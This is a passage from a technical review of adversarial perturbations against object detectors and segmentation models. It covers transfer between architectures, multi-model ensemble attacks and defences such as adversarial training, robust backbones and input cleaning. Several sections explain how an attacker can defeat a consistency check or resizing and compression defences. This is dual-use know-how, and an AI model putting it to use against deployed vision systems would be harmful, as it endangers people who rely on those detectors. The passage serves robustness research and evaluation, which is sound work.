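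The usual measure for such a test is the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random clean image gets a higher score than a random attacked one. Random guessing gives 50%. All 30 pairs of a detector and a segmentation model scored above 85%, most above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

Surprisingly, the best pairs for detecting attacks through disagreement were those where perturbations transfer most easily, such as a Faster R-CNN and a Mask R-CNN with ResNet backbones. Both models fail, but they make different mistakes. Under an attack on the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN, the Faster R-CNN reports far more nonexistent riders and motorcycles than the Mask R-CNN does. The two models also agree closely on clean images, which makes any disagreement easier to notice. Pairing Faster R-CNN with Mask2Former works less well, partly because Mask2Former reports many false objects even on clean images.

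Making a second model fail is much easier than making it give the same wrong answer as the first, so a fall in mAP on both doesn't mean that the perturbation has the same effect on each.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to satisfy it. Chen and colleagues tested this on a pair whose scores match those of the PVT RetinaNet and the ResNet-50 Mask R-CNN:

| Attack | Detector, mAP | Segmentation, mAP | Consistency score |
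|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack adds a term that rewards cosine similarity between the two models' predictions before non-maximum suppression. It brought the score about halfway back to normal while still disabling both models. Even with nearly all the weight on agreement, the check had an AUC of 0.95. A better way of rewarding agreement might weaken the defence more, since this term compares raw predictions while the check compares final boxes and labels.

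### One-way transfer of visible patches

The large clothing patterns in *AdvSerial* transferred best within the YOLO family, where a pattern made for YOLO-v5 succeeded 87% of the time against YOLO-v2. Patterns made for YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN.

Patterns made for the deformable DETR fool YOLO detectors far more often than patterns made for YOLO detectors fool the deformable DETR. The YOLO detectors have Darknet-type backbones and the deformable DETR has a ResNet-50, so a pattern can transfer quite well to a different backbone and detector type if it was made for the right model. *AdvSerial* attributes the asymmetry to differences in detection heads and training objectives, but doesn't test either explanation.

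Transfer was also unreliable within the YOLO family. A pattern made for YOLO-v2 lowered recall to 64% on the small YOLO-v8 and 67% on the small YOLO-v10, but recall was still 92% on the small YOLO-v12, which uses attention in its backbone.

The Faster R-CNN figures need caution because another table in the same paper gives the YOLO-v2 pattern a 79% success rate against Faster R-CNN, far above the 30% maximum in the transfer test. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The patterns also cover about 85% of the body and only have to hide one class of object. They may rely on visible shapes and textures in a way that a change of 8 or 16 grey levels can't.

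### Separating design from training

Finding out why a shared backbone helps would require many models that differ in one respect at a time. Nobody seems to have trained such a set of object detectors, but Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 classifiers that judge whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated. They trained one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets.

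They then attacked each classifier on 2,000 manipulated images with a budget of 8 and tested the attacked images on the other 59. To measure the effect of the backbone, they compared pairs of classifiers that share one with pairs that don't, keeping each side's pretraining and training data the same. They measured the other factors the same way. The table shows how many percentage points each shared factor added to the success rate. AutoAttack is a standard combination of attacks. The second attack is a version of C&W that averages over slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image.

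| What source and target share | AutoAttack | C&W with transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Every factor helped under both attacks, but their order of importance changed. The backbone mattered most with AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered more with the other attack. A perturbation that has to survive small rotations and noise may depend less on one model's architecture and more on the features both models learned in training.

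DAG's tests left open whether perturbations transferred between VGG models because of the models' shared design or their shared starting weights. Among these classifiers, both made a difference. The backbone effect in Chen and colleagues' matrix may therefore reflect training as well as architecture, since the "same ResNet" pairs were probably trained similarly too.

The study has limits as evidence about detectors. Mamede and colleagues trained each classifier only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs. The classifiers also give one yes-or-no answer and don't locate anything. The two kinds of pretraining differ more than those of most detectors, which commonly start from ImageNet.

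The same study shows that testing with a single source can be misleading, because a target that resists perturbations from one source may be vulnerable to those from another. On average, a perturbation from another classifier succeeded 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with the second attack. When the attacker could pick the best source and attack for each image, the rate rose to 64.5%, even without any source that had the target's backbone or its full set of manipulated training images. This is an upper limit, because a real attacker wouldn't know which perturbation to pick without trying them on the target.

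### Attacking several source models at once

That suggests an alternative to feature losses: keep the output loss and attack several source models together. DAG and R-AP did a simple version of this by adding up separately computed perturbations. Cai and colleagues instead computed one perturbation from a weighted sum of the models' losses, so that every step takes all of them into account. For a targeted attack with desired output y*, the attacker lowers

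$$J(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, L_i\big(f_i(x'),\, y^*\big)$$

where f_i is source model i, L_i is the loss that its developers trained it with, and α_i is its weight.

When an attack combines the losses of several classifiers, equal weights work reasonably well because nearly all classifiers use the same cross-entropy loss. Detectors' losses differ in their terms and scales. Faster R-CNN's loss, for example, includes the errors of its region proposal network, a term that YOLO doesn't have. Cai and colleagues found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's in targeted attacks, so weighting the two equally in effect attacks YOLOv3 alone.

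They fix this by dividing the average loss by each model's own loss:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_{j} L_j}{L_i}$$

If YOLOv3's loss is 60 and Faster R-CNN's is 1, the average is 30.5. YOLOv3 gets a weight of 0.51 and Faster R-CNN a weight of 30.5, so each contributes 30.5 to the sum, and halving either loss lowers the sum by the same amount. The gradients, which determine how the pixels change, may still be unequal, but the weighting removes the worst of the imbalance.

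The attacker can then use a few queries to adjust each model's weight to suit the target. They compute a perturbation, test it on the target, and stop if it works. If it fails, they raise or lower one model's weight by a fixed step, compute a new perturbation, and keep whichever weight gives the lowest loss on the target before moving on to the next model. The target has to return enough information to compute that loss, so the attack no longer relies on transfer alone.

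Cai and colleagues tried to make detectors label one object in each of 500 VOC images as a class that wasn't in the image. The table gives success rates with a budget of 10. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 were the source models, and attacks that used queries made at most five.

| Weights | Faster R-CNN (source) | YOLOv3 (source) | RetinaNet | FreeAnchor | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.9 | 91.5 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
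| Equal, then adjusted by queries | 61.4 | 99.4 | 24.3 | 31.0 | 15.4 |
| Balanced | 71.1 | 85.7 | 30.9 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
| Balanced, then adjusted by queries | 86.0 | 96.9 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 29.0 |

Balancing more than doubles the success rate on all three targets, and the queries raise it considerably further. With Faster R-CNN as the only source, however, the attack already succeeded on 31.3% of images against RetinaNet, 40.4% against FreeAnchor and 10.6% against DETR. Adding YOLOv3 with equal weights made the attack much less successful, and balancing only brought it back to about the single-source level. In this test, a second source helped mainly because the weights could then be adjusted to the target.

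Adding source models raised the success rate further, to 68.9% on RetinaNet and 53.2% on DETR with five models and five queries. Most of the improvement came from the first four models.

The segmentation tests are better evidence that using several source models helps without any queries. These attacks were untargeted, with a perturbation budget of 8. A perturbation made on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered the mean IoU of a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone from 78.3 to 24.2. Using two other ResNet-50 models together lowered it to 8.3, and using six models lowered it to 4.9. With 20 queries, the six-model attack lowered it to 1.6.

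Nguyen and colleagues tested the same attack on more recent detectors. Adding SSD and FCOS to the original two source detectors raised DETR's mAP loss from 17% to 25%. Grounding DINO with a Swin-B backbone, which was trained on text as well as images, lost only 4% with two sources and 6% with four. Random noise alone lowered its mAP by 2.5%. Its score on small objects fell more, by 14% with four sources. Since this attack targets a single object, an ensemble that attacks every object in the image would probably do more damage.

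Cai and colleagues also tried to fool a detector and a semantic segmentation model with the same image. Perturbations from an ensemble of detectors rarely worked on the segmentation model, and those from segmentation models almost never worked on the detector. An ensemble of two detectors and two segmentation models succeeded on both 60% to 70% of the time with a perturbation budget of 10, and over 80% of the time with a budget of 20.

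This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose perturbations transferred very well from detection to segmentation. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues counted any error as a success, while Cai and colleagues needed the second model to output one particular wrong label. Different models tend to produce different wrong labels, which is why the consistency check works.

An attacker can also combine several source models with a feature loss. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this for printed camouflage, with a detection loss to lower the detectors' confidence in the target object and a feature loss to disrupt structures that different networks share. It argues that an output loss alone tends to overfit to the source models' decision boundaries. A cosine feature loss might also be easier to balance across source models, because its value has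 the same range on each one.

The main drawback is that the attacker needs a varied set of source models and must compute a gradient from each one at every step.

### Using a transferred perturbation as a starting point

An attacker who can query the target thousands of times can still save work by starting from a perturbation that transfers poorly. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* used one to start a genetic algorithm called GARSDC. The attacker keeps two candidate perturbations, scores both on the target, replaces parts of the worse one with parts of the better one, and adds random changes. A perturbation scores better if it hides real objects and produces false ones. The algorithm works on small patches of the image at a time to keep the search manageable.

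One candidate comes from attacking a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50, and the other from attacking an SSD with a VGG-16. The two are meant to be as different as possible, since only the ResNet has skip connections. The table compares starting points, with a budget of about 13 and at most 4,000 queries per image. PRFA is the search method from *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, and mAP is on a scale of 0 to 1.

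| Search method and starting point | GFL, mAP | Queries | YOLOX, mAP | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.59 | | 0.52 | |
| PRFA, its own start | 0.31 | 3,570 | 0.31 | 3,220 |
| PRFA, from Faster R-CNN | 0.21 | 3,359 | 0.31 | 3,175 |
| GARSDC, from Faster R-CNN | 0.18 | 3,037 | 0.31 | 3,170 |
| GARSDC, from Faster R-CNN and SSD | 0.16 | 1,838 | 0.23 | 2,691 |

The perturbation from Faster R-CNN helped a lot against GFL, which has a modified ResNet-type backbone, but hardly at all against YOLOX, which has its own design. Adding the SSD perturbation helped against both. So the backbone matters here too, and using a second, different source model partly makes up for not knowing the target's backbone.

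Across six detectors, GARSDC needed about 1,000 fewer queries per image than PRFA. The abstract's "by about 1000 times" refers to this difference, not to a thousandfold reduction. GARSDC still needed between 1,800 and 3,100 queries per image, hundreds of times as many as Cai and colleagues allowed. A service could easily notice that many near-identical images.

### What a fair comparison of losses would need

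None of this settles whether a feature loss transfers better than an output loss between current detectors. A fair test would have to meet these conditions:

- Only the loss changes. The source model, budget, number of steps, update rule and random start stay the same.
- The test repeats with several sources, because Chen and colleagues' results varied too much between sources for one to be enough.
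- The images have the same size for both attacks, preferably the size each detector normally takes, because resizing can blur a perturbation.
- The targets include backbones that no source has, with different designs and different pretraining. Otherwise an output loss already does so well that the two may look equal.
- Both losses get the same amount of tuning, on models that aren't among the targets. The feature loss needs a choice of layer, and the output loss needs a choice of how to weigh classes against boxes.
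- The results give the share of clean mAP lost, next to the share lost to random noise of the same size.

No published study appears to have met all of these conditions. TransRPN's ablation came close, but it had no loss on the final output and used detectors that are now old. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated five attacks (DPatch, TOG, DPAttack, CAT and EBAD) with a standardised budget and number of queries. They left out other methods, including DAG, R-AP, UEA and RAD, mostly because the code was outdated or lacked instructions for running it. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares feature and output losses under one protocol, but only on classifiers.

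Comparing feature and output losses directly wouldn't require an especially large experiment. Chen and colleagues already have the models, the images and a full set of results for an output loss. Someone could compute a second set of perturbations on the same 11 models with a feature loss, keep the 40 steps and the budget of 16, and recompute the transfer matrix. The most informative results would be for the 48 pairs that cross between ResNets and transformers, where the output loss removed only about half of the target's score.

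## Making a detector's features harder to damage

If a shared backbone helps perturbations transfer between models, it is also the natural place to defend. But researchers first retrained whole detectors on attacked images, starting from ordinary backbones, and tested them mostly against attacks on output losses.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, an inner attack perturbs each batch of training images to raise the current detector's loss J. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those perturbed images:

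$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} J_\theta(x')\Big]$$

The attack has to run again for every batch because each update changes the detector. Ten steps of PGD per batch make training many times slower, so researchers often use attacks that need less computation.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) adapted this method to detectors, where the inner attack can raise either the class loss or the box loss. Zhang and Wang found that attacking either loss damages both outputs, which share a backbone. But the gradients of the two losses differ in size and sometimes in direction. If brightening a pixel raises the class loss by 3 and lowers the box loss by 2, an attack on the sum brightens the pixel, even though this makes the predicted boxes more accurate.

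MTD makes one adversarial image with a step on the class loss and another with a step on the box loss, then trains on whichever has the higher total loss. The tests used an SSD with a VGG-16 backbone on PASCAL VOC, with a perturbation budget of 8. The figures are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Inner attack during training | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
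| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Sum of the two | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Stronger of the two (MTD) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

MTD gives the best balance, but it lowers clean mAP by 24 points, a third of the total. Oddly, training on the box loss protected better against class-loss attacks than training on the class loss did, and vice versa. This is easier to explain if much of the protection is in the shared backbone rather than in the separate output layers.

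Other papers refined the inner attack. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) proposed CWAT, which balances the object classes and clips each of the two losses so that neither dominates the sum. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) found that attacking the total loss worked no better than attacking the class loss alone. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) added the objectness loss as a third candidate for the attack.

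These refinements may matter less than they seemed to. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested several defences in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, using 20 PGD steps of 2 grey levels each. Under a class-loss attack, SSD scored 19.6 with MTD, 21.0 with CWAT and 20.7 with plain training on the summed loss.

The same test defeated RobustDet, the defence from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022). RobustDet uses a discriminator to detect whether an image is adversarial and adapts the detector's convolutions accordingly. Its developers reported an mAP of 41.5 under a class-loss attack. With the same budget but smaller steps, Li and colleagues reduced it to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. They found that the discriminator detected only large perturbations, so an attacker could evade it with several small updates. In August 2026,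 *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* still ranked RobustDet above MTD and CWAT, based on its published scores.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Li and colleagues started from a backbone adversarially trained on ImageNet, rather than the usual one trained on clean ImageNet images, and then continued adversarial training on the whole detector. They set the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the normal rate so that the backbone would keep what it had learned. To save time, they updated the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation, so adversarial training took about as much compute as ordinary training.

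These are the results for a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on VOC, with a budget of 8:

| Training | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

The robust backbone improved all three scores and recovered about half of the clean mAP lost through adversarial training. Training ten times longer from an ordinary backbone still gave worse results.

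Freezing the robust backbone and training only the rest of the detector still gave 64.5 on clean images and 30.0 under the class-loss attack. Most of the benefit therefore came from ImageNet training, before any training on attacked detection images. But training the backbone at the normal learning rate, with the same optimiser, reduced the scores to 54.2 and 21.2, about what an ordinary backbone gives.

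### Does the backbone matter more than the head?

Li and colleagues also trained three types of detector on COCO: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage FCOS, and DN-DETR, a faster-training version of DETR. Each cell gives the mAP on clean images, followed by the mAP under a class-loss attack with a budget of 4.

| Detector | Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T |
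|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

With the same robust backbone, the three detectors score within 2.5 points of one another under attack. Changing the backbone to ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, adds 4 to 7 points. Part of that gain comes from higher clean scores, but the detectors also lose a smaller share of their mAP under attack, 38–42% instead of 44–48%.

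Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the detection-specific layers. They reason that a perturbation's effect grows as it passes through the network, so it is best to suppress it early. To test this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier in half and adversarially trained one half at a time. Under attack, accuracy was 38.56% with the early layers hardened and 9.88% with the later ones hardened.

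This supports protecting early layers, but both halves of that classifier would belong to a detector's backbone. The detector experiments compare types of head, all of them adversarially trained. A more direct test would compare a detector that has a hardened head and an ordinary frozen backbone with one in which only the backbone is robust.

All the attacks in this study raise the detector's class loss, box loss or both. They pass through the backbone, so the results are indirect evidence that its features are harder to damage. But ImageNet adversarial training mainly protects the features that decide an image's class. An attack that uses a feature loss could still disturb other features, perhaps ones that a segmentation model on the same backbone needs.

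### Limiting how far features can move

A detector can also resist attacks by design. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, built an SSD whose backbone has a limited Lipschitz constant. If g is the part of the network that produces the features, a constant of L means that

$$\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2$$

If L is 3 and the perturbation has a length of 2, the features can move by at most 6. Lébé and colleagues get such a bound by constraining each layer's constant, since these constants multiply from layer to layer. They left the final box layers unconstrained.

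On VOC, this lowered clean mAP from 78.7 to 56.6 but raised mAP from 1.8 to 16.6 under a class-loss attack and from 0.0 to 25.7 under DAG. The perturbations had an L2 norm of 3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a 300 by 300 image, that is a root mean square change of only about 1.5 grey levels, so these scores aren't comparable with those for attacks that can change every pixel by up to 8 levels. On KITTI, with an even smaller perturbation, the constrained detector lost 3 points of clean mAP and scored 65.3 under attack, compared with 22.9 for the ordinary SSD.

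The bound also limits how far a feature attack can move the features in any direction, but a small move in a harmful direction can still hide an object. Lébé and colleagues tested the method only against attacks on the detector's output. The method also can't use ordinary pretrained weights, and nobody has a satisfactory way to constrain a transformer's attention like this.

When trained adversarially, a looser version of the design did slightly worse than an adversarially trained ordinary SSD against the two kinds of attack used in training, but did better against four others, by up to 15 points. Adversarial training therefore seems partly specific to the attacks it uses, which is a reason to doubt that training on output losses fully protects against attacks that use feature losses.

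### Other recent defences

Winter and colleagues found in 2026 that training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims protected detectors better than training on any single attack.

In *AdROD* (2026), adversarial training with visible patches did noticeably worse when the training patches differed from the test patches in both type and target class. *PBCAT* (Li, 2025) combined small patches with faint perturbations over the whole image, and improved detection accuracy by 29.7% over earlier defences under one attack with adversarial textures. *ARMOR* (2026) avoids the inner attack by masking the background of aerial images and putting random patches on the objects, which suits sites with little training data.

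Ideally, a developer would harden a foundation model's public backbone once, and every model built on it would benefit. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes Robust CLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder for this purpose on attacked images without labels. Without labels, the attack used during training presumably has to target the encoder's features, which would make Robust CLIP a rare defence trained against a feature loss. A detector might still lose that robustness during full fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues' detector easily did.

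### Why cleaning the input is a weak defence

Resizing, compressing or denoising an image before detection takes much less computation than retraining, and it can look very effective. Winter and colleagues attacked DETR with AFOG, letting each pixel change by up to 30 grey levels, and reduced its mAP to 13.23. When they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.56, not far below the clean score of 80.3. TransRPN's perturbations, by contrast, largely survived mild resizing.

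AFOG's attack didn't account for that extra resize, but an attacker can include one in the gradient computation. Suppose a defence averages each pair of neighbouring pixels, so that changes of +6 and −6 cancel. If the attacker computes the gradient through the averaging step, both pixels get the same gradient and move in the same direction, so the average changes by 6. Zhang and Wang similarly put a differentiable resizing step in front of YOLO to transfer attacks to SSD, which takes images of a different size.

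If the defence picks its resizing factor or compression quality at random, the attacker can average over many possible choices t:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[J(t(x'))\big]$$

This method is called Expectation over Transformation, and Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a common way to make printed attacks survive changes in lighting and camera angle. The rounding in JPEG compression gives no useful gradient, but an attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. A denoising network is usually differentiable, so it doesn't need this workaround.

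Winter and colleagues excluded AFOG from their benchmark rather than adapt it, so their test doesn't show how much of its strength an attacker could recover by adapting it. They also reviewed defences and concluded that JPEG compression isn't sufficient by itself. Pulfer and colleagues distinguish robustness from security. Models built on DINOv2 withstood blurring, flipping and compression of ordinary images but failed under attack. Good performance on compressed images is therefore weak evidence that compression stops an attacker.

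### Testing a detector before deployment

Testing a detector only with attacks on its output can badly underestimate the risk. Winter and colleagues compared two such attacks, CAA and EBAD, with OSFD, which suppresses a detector's important features and amplifies the features around them. With YOLOv3 as its source model, OSFD removed 84% of YOLOX's mAP. CAA and EBAD removed at most 12%, although they allowed much larger pixel changes. The gap isn't due to the feature loss alone, because OSFD also transforms the images during the attack, and the other two aim to change labels.

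The choice of source model also affects how well an attack transfers. OSFD removed 15% of the mAP of a DINO detector with a Swin-L backbone when the source was a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN, 27% when it was YOLOv3, and 40% when it was a Mask R-CNN with a smaller Swin backbone. Li and colleagues' hardened Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-T backbone scored 36.3 under perturbations from an FCOS with the same backbone, and 41.0 to 42.6 under those from ResNet-50 detectors.

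Keeping fine-tuned weights secret may not stop such attacks if the backbone is public. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* on 352 classifiers built from 21 public backbones. They ran the simple backbone attack with a cosine loss, using the public backbone but not the classifier's weights, training data or labels. On average, this was almost as effective as attacking the classifier directly. It was also at least as effective as attacking a near-copy made with the same training recipe.

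They report that the attack worked whether the developer had trained only the last layers or every weight. But Pulfer and colleagues found that full fine-tuning removed most of a similar attack's effect. Differences in backbones and perturbation sizes may explain the disagreement. Neither study tested detectors, but a developer shouldn't count on secrecy when the backbone is public.

The evaluator should first attack the deployed weights directly, using small steps and including any resizing or compression in the gradient. This test would have exposed RobustDet's weakness before anyone relied on it. The evaluator should then attack the public checkpoint with a feature loss, and finally attack another detector fine-tuned from that checkpoint with both a feature loss and an output loss.
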